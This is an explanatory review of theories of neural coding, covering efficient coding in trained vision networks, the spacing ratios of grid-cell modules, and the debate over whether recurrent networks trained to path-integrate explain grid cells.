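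In natural images, low spatial frequencies have the most variance, so a network learns coarse patterns before fine ones. Benjamin and colleagues found that their network could detect steadily finer patterns as it trained, much as children's vision sharpens with age. They counted a pattern as detected when the network's sensitivity to it passed a fixed cutoff, so the comparison concerns the shape of the curve of finest detectable pattern over time, not how long the learning takes.

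But this is only one kind of efficiency. Whitening gives components with more variance a lower gain. For variances of 4 and 1, the gains are in the ratio of 1 to 2, while the half-trained network has a higher gain for the component with more variance. Its gains are more like those of an efficient filter for very noisy input. Gradient descent can therefore explain why a system is more sensitive to common features, but this derivation doesn't explain the retina's centre-surround filters.

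### Frequency and usefulness

A network that classifies images might favour common features simply because they are more useful for the task. Benjamin and colleagues separated frequency from usefulness with a small nonlinear network that sorted striped images into 60 ranges of orientation. Some orientations occurred up to three times as often as others. During training, they deleted some of the correct answers, with more deletions for the common orientations, until every orientation provided the same total information about the answers. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations. It did not learn features that carried no information about the answers, however common they were.

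The linear theory suggests that this preference could depend on when training stops. If $c_i$ is the covariance between component $i$ and the desired output, the equation for a single layer becomes

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = c_i - \lambda_i\sigma_i,$$

and the gain approaches $c_i/\lambda_i$. Take two features that are equally correlated with the output and have variances of 4 and 1. The covariance of the first is twice as large, so its gain starts to grow twice as fast, but its final gain is only half as large. The network is more sensitive to the first feature at the beginning and to the second from about $t = 0.6$. In deep nonlinear networks the outcome may be different, and Benjamin and colleagues warn that the linear theory cannot identify exactly which features such networks learn first.

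### Byproduct or mechanism?

Engineers trained ResNet18 to classify photographs correctly, not to use few resources. If it is more sensitive to common hues than classification requires, the excess is a byproduct of gradient descent. Its sensitivity does match image statistics, but that match is not evidence that training favoured an economical code.

In a brain, the same mechanism could have a function. An animal has limited time to learn about its surroundings, and it may do best by learning the common features first. Benjamin and colleagues expect evolution to have selected suitable constraints on learning. If so, evolution selected the learning rule for its effect on what young animals learn, and the tuning of particular cells follows from that rule and the animal's experience. Efficient coding would still be part of the explanation, but the scarce resource would be experience rather than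 spikes or nerve fibres.

The preference for common features should weaken with further learning if the limit is experience, but remain if the limit is noise or energy. In the linear copying network, where experience is the limit, the preference eventually disappears. Human adults are still better at judging horizontal and vertical lines than slanted ones after decades of practice, which seems to favour a lasting limit. But Benjamin and colleagues point out that learning may slow once an animal performs its tasks well enough, leaving the rarer features only partly learned. One test would be to train the same artificial networks for much longer and see whether their preferences fade.

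Chance wiring could also be a mechanism. If haphazard connections already give most cortical cells a useful orientation preference, there would be little selection pressure for more precise wiring. The preference would be useful from the start, but its existence would not be evidence that selection shaped it. The differences between real cortex and the chance model, such as real cortex's longer receptive fields and lower density of pinwheels, are a better place to look for the effects of selection or learning.

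## Why are grid cells arranged in lattices of several sizes?

Efficient coding began as a theory of the senses, but some theorists also use it to explain cells that track where an animal is. When a rat explores a room, a place cell in its hippocampus fires at one or a few locations. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, the main source of input to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many locations, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. The room contains no such lattice, so the pattern probably originates in the brain's circuits. The lattices come in several sizes, with fairly regular steps between them, and theorists have tried to derive the size of these steps by counting the neurons that different step sizes would require.

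### The lattices and their spacings

A grid cell fires in patches of floor called firing fields, and its spacing is the distance between neighbouring fields. Stensola, Stensola and colleagues (2012), in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized*, recorded 968 grid cells in 15 rats as they searched for food in square boxes. In every rat, the spacings clustered around a few values. One rat's 62 cells formed clusters at about 39, 48, 65 and 98 centimetres. Cells in the same cluster also had lattices with the same orientation, and such a group is called a module. Within a module, the lattices are shifted copies of one another, and together their fields cover the whole floor.

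Stensola and colleagues detected at most four or five modules in any one rat, but their electrodes covered at most about half of the axis along which spacing increases. They estimate that the full number is in the upper single digits.

Each module's spacing was on average 1.42 times that of the next smaller one. The average was almost the same for the smallest pair of modules (1.40) as for the largest (1.43), which suggests a geometric progression. But individual rats were much less regular, with ratios of 1.25, 1.34 and 1.51 in the rat above. *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* (Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian, 2015) reanalysed all 24 pairs of modules and found that the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.17.

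Other recordings gave somewhat different averages. Kang and Balasubramanian (2019), in *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*, list three data sets with means of 1.64 (6 pairs), 1.42 (24 pairs) and 1.56 (11 pairs). The individual ratios range from 1.1 to 2.0. A theory therefore has to explain an average between about 1.4 and 1.7 and allow for a lot of variation. It may not be right to look for a constant ratio. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, consider it unclear whether a geometric progression fits the data well, partly because recording several modules at once is hard.

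### Counting neurons

Wei and colleagues propose that the coarse modules give a rough location and each finer module narrows it down. A rat on an 8-metre track could locate itself to the nearest metre with eight place cells, each firing along one metre. Six grid cells working in pairs could do the same. The first pair distinguishes the left half of the track from the right, the second distinguishes the two quarters within each half, and the third distinguishes the two metres within each quarter. Cells in the finer pairs fire in several places, but the coarser pairs determine which of those places the rat is in.

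On a floor, let $\lambda_i$ be the spacing of module $i$, counting from the coarsest, and $l_i$ the diameter of its firing fields. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the brain uses only the most active cell in each module. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The cells of a module have to cover one full repeat of the lattice. The number of cells they need is proportional to the area of the repeat divided by the area of a field, so $n_i \propto (\lambda_i/l_i)^2$.
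2. After the brain has used module $i$, the animal could be anywhere in a circle of diameter $l_i$. A cell in the next module must not have two fields inside this circle, which requires $\lambda_{i+1} \ge l_i$.
3. Larger fields mean fewer cells, so the best field diameter is the largest one allowed, $l_i = \lambda_{i+1}$. The number of cells in the module is then proportional to $r_i^2$, where $r_i = \lambda_i/\lambda_{i+1}$.
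4. The ratios multiply to $R$, the largest spacing divided by the smallest field diameter. This is the range of the code divided by its resolution, and the animal's needs determine it. (For the finest module, $r_m$ is the spacing divided by the field diameter.) For a fixed product, the sum of the squares is smallest when all the ratios are equal.

With $m$ modules and a common ratio $r$, the total number of neurons is therefore

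$$N \propto m\,r^2, \qquad r^m = R.$$

Substituting $m = \ln R/\ln r$ gives

$$N \propto \ln R \cdot \frac{r^2}{\ln r}, \qquad \frac{dN}{dr} \propto \frac{r\,(2\ln r - 1)}{(\ln r)^2}.$$

The derivative is zero when $\ln r = \tfrac12$, so the best ratio is $r = \sqrt{e} \approx 1.65$. It doesn't depend on $R$.

The same reasoning favours a triangular lattice. Step 2 limits how close together two fields can be, and the cells of a module have to cover the floor area that belongs to one field. This area is $\lambda^2$ in a square lattice but $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\lambda^2$ in a triangular lattice with the same spacing, so a triangular module needs about 13 per cent fewer cells. This is the problem of packing equal discs as densely as possible on a plane, and the triangular lattice is the known solution.

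### A flat optimum

Suppose a rat needs to know its position to within 1 centimetre over a range of 10 metres, so $R = 1000$. The table shows the relative number of neurons for several ratios. Real animals have whole numbers of modules, but this barely changes the result.

| Ratio $r$ | Modules $m$ | Cells per module, $r^2$ | Total, $m r^2$ | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 37.9 | 1.44 | 54.6 | 45% |
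| 1.4 | 20.5 | 1.96 | 40.2 | 7% |
| 1.65 | 13.8 | 2.72 | 37.6 | 0% |
| 2 | 10.0 | 4 | 39.9 | 6% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 9 | 56.6 | 51% |

For any $R$, a ratio of 1.4 requires only 7 per cent more neurons than the best ratio, and a ratio of 2 requires only 6 per cent more. The theory disfavours ratios like 1.2 or 3, but an average between 1.4 and 2 is weak evidence that evolution optimised the ratio. Uneven steps hardly change the number of neurons either. By the same formula, the ratios of 1.25, 1.34 and 1.51 in Stensola and colleagues' rat require about 1 per cent more neurons than three equal steps between the same smallest and largest spacings.

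Using several modules reduces the total far more than optimising the exact ratio does. With a single module covering the whole range, $r$ would be 1000 and the total would be 1,000,000 instead of 38. That module would in effect be a set of place cells. Selection could therefore have strongly favoured lattices of several sizes while having little effect on the exact ratio.

Wei and colleagues also considered a more realistic decoder that combines the noisy spikes of all the cells. The spikes of one module indicate one likely position in each repeat of the lattice, and the decoder multiplies the probabilities of each position across modules. If the finer lattice is too fine, peaks next to the correct one fall where the coarser modules still leave some probability, and the decoded position may be wrong. A smaller ratio reduces this risk, so the best ratio drops to about 1.44. The best lattice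 is again triangular.

With this decoder, any ratio between 1.28 and 1.66 stays within 5 per cent of the minimum, and with the simpler decoder any ratio between 1.43 and 1.96 does. Wei and colleagues regard the overlap as a strength, since the conclusion does not depend much on how the brain reads the code, and small differences between animals do little harm. But almost any average ratio from 1.3 to 2 would have agreed with one decoder or the other.

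The simpler decoder also predicts that the spacing should be 1.65 times the width of a field. The measured ratio was 1.63 in normal mice and 1.66 in mutant mice with larger spacings. This agreement is impressive, but other decoders that rely on the most active cell predict different values, and a field's measured width depends on where one draws its edge.

### Longer range or fewer errors

Wei and colleagues assume that the largest spacing roughly matches the area over which the animal has to tell places apart. Fiete and colleagues had earlier proposed a code that can cover distances much longer than the largest spacing. Suppose an animal is on a track, and three modules with patterns that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 metres each record its position within their own repeat. At 17 metres from the start, they record 2, 1 and 2, the remainders when 17 is divided by 3, 4 and 5. No other whole number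 of metres below 60 has the same three remainders, so $3 + 4 + 5 = 12$ cells can distinguish 60 positions. As *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) explains, the range of such a code grows exponentially with the number of modules. The code is also easy to update, because each module only has to add the animal's movement to its own value.

Sreenivasan and Fiete suggested that animals could use the spare capacity to correct errors. If the animal never goes beyond the first 12 metres, only 12 of the 60 combinations match places it visits. At 7 metres the remainders are 1, 3 and 2. If noise changes the last remainder to 3, the combination belongs to 43 metres, which is out of range, so the brain could detect the error. With more modules, it could also work out which module made the error.

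This code does not need spacings in a constant ratio, and the original proposal used spacings of similar size. Wei and colleagues argue that its long range is unnecessary, because the measured hierarchy of spacings can already cover the 20 to 100 metres that a rat plausibly needs. They also found that lattices with their preferred ratio could represent distances beyond the largest spacing if each module had more cells, so an animal might benefit from both kinds of code.

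*Robust and efficient coding with grid cells* (Vágó and Ujfalussy, 2018) studied how much the choice of spacings affects the range of a grid code. The range was extremely sensitive to the exact spacings when there was no noise, but with noise and a realistic number of modules, even randomly chosen spacings came close to the best possible range. A rat's spacings could therefore perform very well in this code even if nothing had selected them for it.

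### An animal that moves

The theories so far treat the animal as stationary while the brain works out its position. In *An efficient coding theory for a dynamic trajectory predicts non-uniform allocation*, Mosheiff, Agmon and colleagues (2017) instead asked how best to represent a moving animal's position. If a rat moves 5 centimetres, it crosses a tenth of a repeat in a module with 50-centimetre spacing but only a twentieth in one with 100-centimetre spacing. Spikes from the coarser module therefore stay informative for longer, so that module needs fewer cells.

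If the rat wanders at random, the mean squared error of the position estimate from a module with spacing $\lambda$ and $n$ cells is proportional to $\lambda/\sqrt n$. The typical error stays a fixed fraction of the spacing only if the mean squared error is proportional to $\lambda^2$, which requires $n \propto 1/\lambda^2$. In the complete theory, the ratio of successive spacings approaches $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ for the finest modules. Each module then has twice as many cells as the next coarser one, so the finest contains about half of all grid cells.

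The predicted ratio is very close to the 1.42 that Stensola and colleagues measured, but the prediction depends on how the animal moves. In *A Theory for Efficient Coding of a Dynamic Trajectory Predicts non-Uniform Allocation* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, the best ratio was 1.5 for an animal that moves at a constant velocity in a direction unknown to the decoder. In that case, the number of cells per module also changes by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.

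The earlier version also simulated different ways of distributing about 10,000 cells among ten modules. The best distribution left an error of 1.3 centimetres. Giving every module the same number of cells made the error about 1.5 times as large, and giving most of the cells to the coarse modules made it about 3.4 times as large.

### Keeping track of movement

Wei and colleagues assumed that grid cells come in modules and then looked for the best arrangement of those modules. Dorrell and Whittington argue that an efficient code for position would not have modules. Each cell in a module responds the same way at two points a lattice step apart, so the module's combined activity cannot distinguish those points. Rotating or rescaling the lattices of individual cells would remove this ambiguity and usually improve the code.

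One proposed explanation for the shared lattice is that it makes path integration easy. An animal doing path integration keeps track of its position by adding up its movements. Within a module, the active cell and the animal's movement determine which cell should become active next, and the rule is the same everywhere in the room. If each cell had fields scattered at random, the brain would need to learn separate rules for different combinations of active cells.

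Dorrell and Whittington tested this by searching numerically for the best code with a small number of neurons. When the code had to support path integration, several modules of grid cells appeared. Without this requirement, the best cells had several irregularly placed fields. Both results depended on a measure of accuracy that increases little when positions the code already distinguishes well are separated further. With a simpler measure, at most one module appeared. So efficient coding may explain the details of the lattices, but only if the code must also support a task.

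Experimental evidence also suggests that animals use grid cells for path integration. Gil and colleagues removed a type of receptor from a region of the mouse brain that includes the entorhinal cortex. This disrupted grid cells but left other spatially tuned cells intact, and it impaired the animals' path integration.

*Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing is explained by a neural sequence* (RG, Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) derives the lattice from a related task, representing the path an animal takes. Two groups of cells firing one after the other must indicate the direction of movement, and the code must distinguish all directions equally well. If each field has six neighbours, all seven fields must belong to different groups.

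Seven groups are enough to cover a floor of any size. The groups are numbered 0 to 6. A step east adds 1 to the group number, a step north-east adds 3 and a step north-west adds 2, while steps in the opposite directions subtract the same amounts. The numbers wrap around, so 0 follows 6. If group 2 fires and then group 5, the animal has moved one step north-east. With this numbering, the fields of each group form a triangular lattice.

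RG and colleagues prove that such a code requires periodic firing and that the hexagonal pattern is the most economical solution. They conclude that this is probably why grid cells exist. But proving that a lattice best solves a problem doesn't show that evolution favoured it for that reason. The argument also explains little about why there are several sizes. Dorrell and Whittington note that it relies on cells being either on or off and on space being divided into discrete patches, and that it doesn't easily extend to several modules.

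The seven-group code, taken literally, also spaces its fields $\sqrt7 \approx 2.65$ field widths apart, more than the 1.63 measured in mice. The comparison is rough because real fields overlap and have no sharp edges.

### Modules that form by themselves

Balasubramanian, who had helped to develop the economy argument, later showed with Kang that a circuit can produce similar ratios without optimising anything. Their model has 12 sheets of neurons, stacked along the axis along which grid spacing increases in the brain. Each neuron inhibits others at a certain distance on its own sheet, so the activity settles into a triangular pattern of spots. Signals about the animal's movement shift this pattern across the sheet. A neuron fires whenever a spot passes over it, so it fires at a lattice of locations in the room.

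The distance over which neurons inhibit one another determines the spacing. Kang and Balasubramanian increased this distance gradually from sheet to sheet. When the sheets were independent, the spacing also increased gradually and there were no modules. They then added excitatory connections between neighbouring sheets, which make the sheets more likely to share a pattern. With these connections, several sheets in a row had the same spacing before it jumped to the next value.

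The size of the jump comes from geometry. Even where the spacing changes, the excitatory connections favour patterns in which many spots on the two sheets coincide. A suitable third of the points in a triangular lattice form another triangular lattice, with spacing $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ times as large and rotated by 30 degrees. In the simulations, the spacing ratio averaged 1.74 and the rotation averaged 29.5 degrees. When the inhibition distance increased less steeply and the connections spread more widely, the spots coincided only in some areas, the ratio averaged 1.39 and the rotation was about 7 degrees. Across simulations with various settings, the average ratio was 1.52 and was nearly the same for smaller and larger modules.

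The model therefore reproduces the averages about as well as the coding theories do. However, its ratios depend on settings that Kang and Balasubramanian chose, and its excitatory connections between modules were still hypothetical when they published it. *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (Khona, Chandra and Fiete, 2025) presents another circuit model that turns a smooth gradient into discrete modules. It predicts that the ratio changes from one pair of modules to the next, and Dorrell and Whittington say that this too seems to match the measurements well.

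A circuit that forms modules by itself is compatible with the economy argument, because selection could have preserved the circuit for the neurons it saves. But the optimum is so flat that the ratio could also come from the circuit's geometry, with selection removing only very wasteful arrangements. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* cites recordings in which Guardamagna and colleagues found up to three modules in ten-day-old rat pups, before the pups had opened their eyes or explored. The modules therefore cannot have come from exploring a room, but this doesn't show whether natural selection shaped the circuit that produces them or its geometry was a byproduct.

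### Where the predictions differ

Many theories can produce a ratio between 1.4 and 1.7, so other measurements, such as the effects of destroying a single module, are more useful for telling them apart. In the hierarchical code of Wei and colleagues, losing the finest module should make the animal's sense of position less precise, while losing a coarse one should make it confuse places that are far apart. In a code with similar spacings, losing any module should cause confusion over many distances. In Kang and Balasubramanian's circuit, damage at one point along the axis should immediately change the spacing or orientation of lattices elsewhere. The lesions that Wei and colleagues reviewed don't distinguish between the coding theories because they removed modules of several sizes at once.

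The circuit model, unlike the economy argument, also predicts that pairs of modules with larger ratios tend to have larger differences in orientation. Most recordings come from square or rectangular boxes, whose walls can influence the orientation of the lattices, so Kang and Balasubramanian recommend testing the prediction in round boxes.

Some evidence seems to count against strong connections between modules. When Stensola and colleagues shortened one side of a box from 150 to 100 centimetres, the larger lattices shrank with it while the smallest barely changed. Kang and Balasubramanian reply that the walls may have distorted the lattices, so the experiment may not be a good test. Lykken and colleagues (2025), in *Functional independence of entorhinal grid cell modules enables remapping*, moved rats from one familiar environment to another and found that each module shifted by its own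 amount. Connections that keep the spots of neighbouring modules aligned should prevent this. Place cells in the hippocampus changed their firing locations when the modules shifted. Independent shifts may also be useful, since they give the hippocampus a new combination of inputs in each environment. This use could be a reason for having several modules, apart from saving neurons.

The economy argument is harder to reconcile with recordings in three-dimensional space. Wei and colleagues predicted that if animals such as flying bats have three-dimensional grids, the fields should be arranged like densely packed spheres. In the simple version of the theory, the ratio between the scales of successive modules would be about $e^{1/3} \approx 1.40$. According to Dorrell and Whittington, later recordings showed fields that appear randomly scattered. Perhaps grid cells are specialised for movement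 on surfaces, but the packing argument doesn't explain why they would be.

Counting the cells in each module could separate the two efficiency theories. In the economy argument, equal ratios imply equal numbers of cells, whereas Mosheiff and colleagues predict that the number doubles with each finer module. Stensola and colleagues recorded many more cells with small spacings, but their electrodes did not sample all modules equally. Mosheiff and colleagues also predict that downstream cells should combine grid-cell spikes over about a millisecond for the finest module and up to about a second for the coarsest. Neither the economy argument nor the circuit models require this difference.

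## Do networks trained to navigate explain grid cells?

Most theorists who study grid cells start from the lattice and look for a problem it solves well. Others start from the problem, by training an artificial network to do path integration and then checking whether its units have lattices. If lattices appeared in most networks that learned this task, and not in networks that learned something else, that would be good evidence that grid cells exist for path integration.

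### A network that keeps track of position

The usual network is recurrent, which means that its hidden units receive their own previous activations along with each new input. A simple version computes the next activations $g_{t+1}$ from the current ones, $g_t$, and the animal's velocity, $v_t$:

$$g_{t+1} = \phi(W g_t + M v_t + b).$$

Here $W$ and $M$ hold weights, $b$ holds constants, and the function $\phi$ acts on each unit separately. A simulated animal wanders around a box, often 2.2 metres square. The network receives the animal's starting point and then only its velocities. Training reduces the difference between the network's output and a target that encodes the animal's true position. Afterwards, the researchers average each hidden unit's activation at every place on the floor and compare the resulting map with maps from real grid cells.

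Two groups reported grid-like maps in 2018. Cueva and Wei trained networks to output the animal's coordinates and found lattices, though these were often square. Banino and colleagues used a more elaborate network, whose output units imitated place cells, and reported triangular lattices. In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation of when such patterns form. They published a longer version in 2023 as *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*.

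The longer paper reports that the units in Banino and colleagues' network were no more grid-like than maps made by blurring random noise, and that the network usually stopped tracking the animal once it left the training area. Sorscher and colleagues got better results from a simpler network. Preventing negative activations produced regular triangular lattices, and a small penalty on the weights made path integration work outside the training area. The network's stable activity patterns formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. This is expected of cells that share a lattice, because moving one lattice step in either of two directions returns the population to the same state. Recordings from real grid cells also show a torus.

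According to the paper's summary, grids arise in "neural networks trained to path integrate under simple biologically plausible constraints". A natural inference is that the function of grid cells is path integration.

### More than 11,000 networks

In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this inference by training more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate. They used four kinds of recurrent network, four activation functions and three optimisers. They also varied the initial weights, the penalty on large weights and the amount of dropout, which switches off random units during training. The most important variable turned out to be the target:

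- Cartesian targets are the animal's two coordinates.
- Polar targets are a distance and an angle.
- Gaussian targets use many output units, each with a bump of activity around its own preferred place.
- Centre-surround targets add a ring of inhibition around each bump, by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one. The two versions are the difference of Gaussians and the difference of softmaxes.

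Trying every combination would have taken too much computation, so Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids. They counted a network as successful if its average error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a high grid score. This score measures how well a unit's activity map matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees. The test is lenient, since some maps without a repeating pattern also score highly.

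Most networks learned the task, but few had even one grid-like unit. Lattices appeared with difference-of-softmaxes targets, but not with Cartesian, polar or Gaussian ones.

The share of networks with grids doesn't tell us how likely evolution was to produce grid cells, because it depends on which settings the researchers sampled. Comparing training targets is more informative. Networks learned to track position with all of them, so the task alone cannot explain the grids.

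### How the target produces a lattice

Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains why the target matters so much. They leave out movement and work out which hidden maps would best reproduce the target through a weighted sum. If the target has the same statistics at every location, its principal components are waves, just as they are for images. The best map is then a wave at the frequency where the target has the most power.

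A Gaussian bump has most power at frequency zero, which corresponds to a uniform map. The difference of softmaxes removes this power. A softmax scales the outputs so that they add up to 1, so subtracting one softmax from another leaves outputs that add up to 0. Suppose the narrow bump has width $\sigma$ and the wide one $2\sigma$. For waves of length $2\pi/k$, the amplitude is then proportional to

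$$F(k) = e^{-\sigma^2 k^2/2} - e^{-2\sigma^2 k^2}.$$

This is zero at $k=0$ and largest at $k \approx 0.96/\sigma$, so the best waves are about $6.5\sigma$ long. If $\sigma = 12$ centimetres, the waves are 78 centimetres long and form a triangular lattice with a spacing of 91 centimetres. Doubling $\sigma$ doubles the spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the spacing in trained networks increases with the width of the target. Because the researcher chooses that width, the networks cannot predict the spacing in a rat.

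Waves of the best length can run in any direction, and the network can combine them in many ways. Requiring activations to be non-negative favours one of these combinations. The table compares three patterns, each scaled to a variance of 1.

| Pattern | Waves | Highest value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Square lattice | 2, at right angles | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| Triangular lattice | 3, at 60 degrees | 2.45 | −1.22 |

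The triangular lattice has the shallowest troughs, so it needs the least added activity to stay above zero. Without the ban on negative activity, the theory predicts square lattices when the target is wide compared with the box, because only a few waves fit and they run parallel to the walls. It predicts irregular patterns when the target is narrower. Sorscher and colleagues use the first prediction to explain Cueva and Wei's square lattices and the second to explain Banino and colleagues' noisy ones.

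A single target width favours a single grid spacing, which helps explain why nearly all the networks with grids had only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to imitate several modules by gradually changing the target width across networks. The ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the roughly 1.4 measured in rats.

Small changes to the target can remove the lattices. Several papers described the target as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published code used a difference of softmaxes. If the heights are equal, a Gaussian twice as wide as the other has four times its volume, so subtracting it leaves about 100 times as much power at frequency zero as at the best wavelength, by the same calculation as above. Networks trained on the target that the papers described did not develop grids.

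Real place cells differ even more from the target. Many have several fields of different sizes, and they don't have an inhibitory ring. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the targets more realistic by giving each output unit an average of four fields and varying their widths, the networks tracked position just as accurately but no longer had grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington consider the targets' unrealistic shape a more serious problem than the sensitivity to settings, because the brain might use the right settings.

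Sorscher and colleagues also trained a network that receives place-cell activity as input and does no path integration. It developed square, irregular or triangular patterns under the same conditions that produced each pattern in the recurrent networks. Lattices in a trained network are therefore poor evidence that path integration produced them.

### What the two groups still dispute

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that the new results fit their theory, because grids emerge "precisely when prior theory predicts they should". The other group, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, objected in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that the theory describes the frequencies in the target and is not a theory of path integration.

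The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accounts imply that path integration alone is not enough to produce lattices, and that whether lattices form depends largely on the shape of the target. Both groups also found only one module per network. Part of their disagreement is about presentation. Schaeffer and colleagues complain that the highlights, summary and introduction of the 2023 paper don't stress the target. The complaint is fair, although a short blurb on the paper's first page does call centre-surround outputs essential.

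They disagree about how well the theory predicts what networks learn:

- **Gaussian targets.** Sorscher's group released code in which these targets produce square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it used a more complex network with 50 per cent dropout. Reducing the dropout removed the lattices without making path integration worse.
- **Width of the target.** Sorscher's group found grids at all widths from 11 to 13 centimetres and called the result robust. Schaeffer's group tried 8 to 20 centimetres and found that modest changes could remove the grids, even in networks as large as those in the reply.
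- **Difference of Gaussians.** Schaeffer's group trained 1,086 networks with settings for which the theory predicts lattices. Only one had grid scores as good as those from the difference of softmaxes, and two copies that differed only in their random seed did not.
- **Triangular or square.** The theory says that banning negative activations favours triangular lattices. In Schaeffer's group's experiments, the ban increased the scores for both kinds, and the same networks contained both.

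So the theory seems better at identifying targets that won't produce lattices than ones that will. It calculates the best maps for a simplified problem, and a recurrent network may never reach them. The box may also matter. In the theory, waves complete a whole number of cycles along each wall, and no three such waves form an exact equilateral triangle. Only about three of the 78-centimetre waves fit across the box, so there are few good approximations, while a square lattice can fit exactly.

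### Which units do the work?

Path integration affects the lattices, even if it doesn't produce them on its own. In networks that only reproduce a target, the lattices tend to fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other. Dorrell and Whittington report that adding path integration aligns the two groups, so the lattices share one orientation as they do in a real module.

A simple case shows why. Two units whose activations are $\cos kx$ and $\sin kx$ can represent a position $x$ along a line. After a step $\Delta$, their new activations are

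$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos k(x+\Delta)\\ \sin k(x+\Delta)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos k\Delta & -\sin k\Delta\\ \sin k\Delta & \cos k\Delta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos kx\\ \sin kx\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix depends on the step but not on $x$, so the same weights work everywhere. Each additional wave needs another pair of dimensions. A small population can therefore represent only a few waves, and cells built from the same three waves have lattices with the same spacing and orientation.

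However, the grid-like units may not be the ones that keep track of position. Dorrell and Whittington describe experiments by Schøyen and colleagues and by Pettersen and colleagues in which standard recurrent networks could path-integrate without their grid cells. Other units, which were active in parallel bands across the floor, seemed to do the path integration. Chu and colleagues explained in 2025 that such networks split the task into two one-dimensional problems and then combine the bands into lattices because the training objective rewards lattices. If so, the lattices' function in these networks is to satisfy the objective rather than to update position.

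The brain seems to use a different mechanism from trained networks. Some entorhinal cells fire at lattice points only when the animal faces a particular direction. In the leading circuit models, these conjunctive cells receive input from a grid cell and pass activity to another whose lattice is shifted in that direction. Connections estimated from spike timing match this arrangement, but no trained network has been shown to use it.

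Grid cells are also a minority in the medial entorhinal cortex, where most cells have no neat pattern. In *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues asked whether these irregular cells matter less. They recorded 620 cells in 12 mice and used weighted sums of the responses of one animal's cells to predict the responses of another's. The predictions were no worse for the irregular cells than for grid cells, so the irregular responses are not just noise.

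The best of their trained networks predicted the recordings almost as well as recordings from other mice did. When Nayebi and colleagues deleted units from this network, it still worked well, and it made very little difference whether they removed grid and border cells (border cells fire near walls) or irregular ones. They concluded that irregular cells are probably just as involved in path integration as grid and border cells. But a network with many spare units could also lose either kind without much harm. Gil and colleagues did impair path integration in mice by selectively disrupting grid cells, which suggests that grid cells have a special role there.

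The case for applying the network's result to mice depends on how well it predicts their cells, and Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that this is a good guide. Networks of this type had few grid cells, one module and unrealistic targets. They suggest that the networks predict well because their activity has many dimensions, which gives a weighted sum more to work with. One measure of this is the participation ratio,

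$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of principal component $i$. Ten components with equal variance give $D = 10$. If one has a variance of 91 and the other nine have 1 each, $D$ is only 1.2.

Networks with a higher participation ratio predicted the mouse cells better. This is only a correlation, and Schaeffer and colleagues call it preliminary, but other groups found similar relationships in macaque vision and human hearing. A network could therefore predict a brain area's activity well without working in the same way.

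### Grids without a designed target

Newer work tries to obtain grids without giving the network place cells to imitate. One approach asks the hidden activations to preserve short distances. If $g(x)$ is the list of activations at position $x$, training reduces the average of

$$e^{-|x-x'|^2/2\sigma^2}\,\big(|x-x'| - |g(x)-g(x')|\big)^2$$

over pairs of positions. The first factor gives little weight to pairs much farther apart than $\sigma$. Pettersen and colleagues combined this objective with nonnegative activations and a term for total activity, and obtained triangular lattices even without path integration. Xu and colleagues had found that a similar term produces lattices in networks with Gaussian targets, which have none without it.

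Dorrell and Whittington show that this works in much the same way as a difference of softmaxes, though it looks more natural. Waves much longer than $\sigma$ hardly change over the distances that matter, while very short waves make distant places look alike. The objective therefore favours an intermediate wavelength, and $\sigma$ again sets the spacing. The objective also produces only one module, whose lattices align only if the network has to path-integrate.

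Explaining why there are several modules requires a different measure of accuracy. Suppose one code gives two places identical activations but separates another pair by 4 units, while a second code separates both pairs by 2. The sum of squared distances is 16 for the first code and 8 for the second, so by that measure the first is better, even though it cannot distinguish two of the places. Dorrell and colleagues instead used a penalty of $e^{-d^2/2}$ for each pair at distance $d$. The total penalty is 1.00 for the first code and 0.27 for the second, so the second is better. This penalty favours codes with several modules, in which two places may share an active cell in one module but differ in another.

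Schaeffer's group used this idea in a self-supervised network, which has no target output. Its training objective rewards keeping the representations of different positions apart, preserves short distances and limits the network's capacity. The network must also update its activations consistently as the animal moves. It developed several modules, each with aligned lattices. Dorrell and Whittington know of only one other model, their own, in which this is the optimal solution. The result is much better than those of the earlier networks, and it supports a role for path integration alongside accurate coding.

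Their calculations also show that these two requirements are not enough to produce grid cells when there are more neurons than positions to distinguish. Place cells were then the best code under every objective they tried, even when the code had to support path integration. This is probably not a problem for the theory, because a rat has tens of thousands of grid cells, whereas a square 20 metres wide contains 4 million positions a centimetre apart.

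A larger gap is that the models with several modules have no conjunctive cells, which combine position with direction. These models don't need such cells because velocity changes the recurrent weights directly. Standard recurrent networks could in principle develop conjunctive cells, but so far they have used bands instead and struggled to form several modules.

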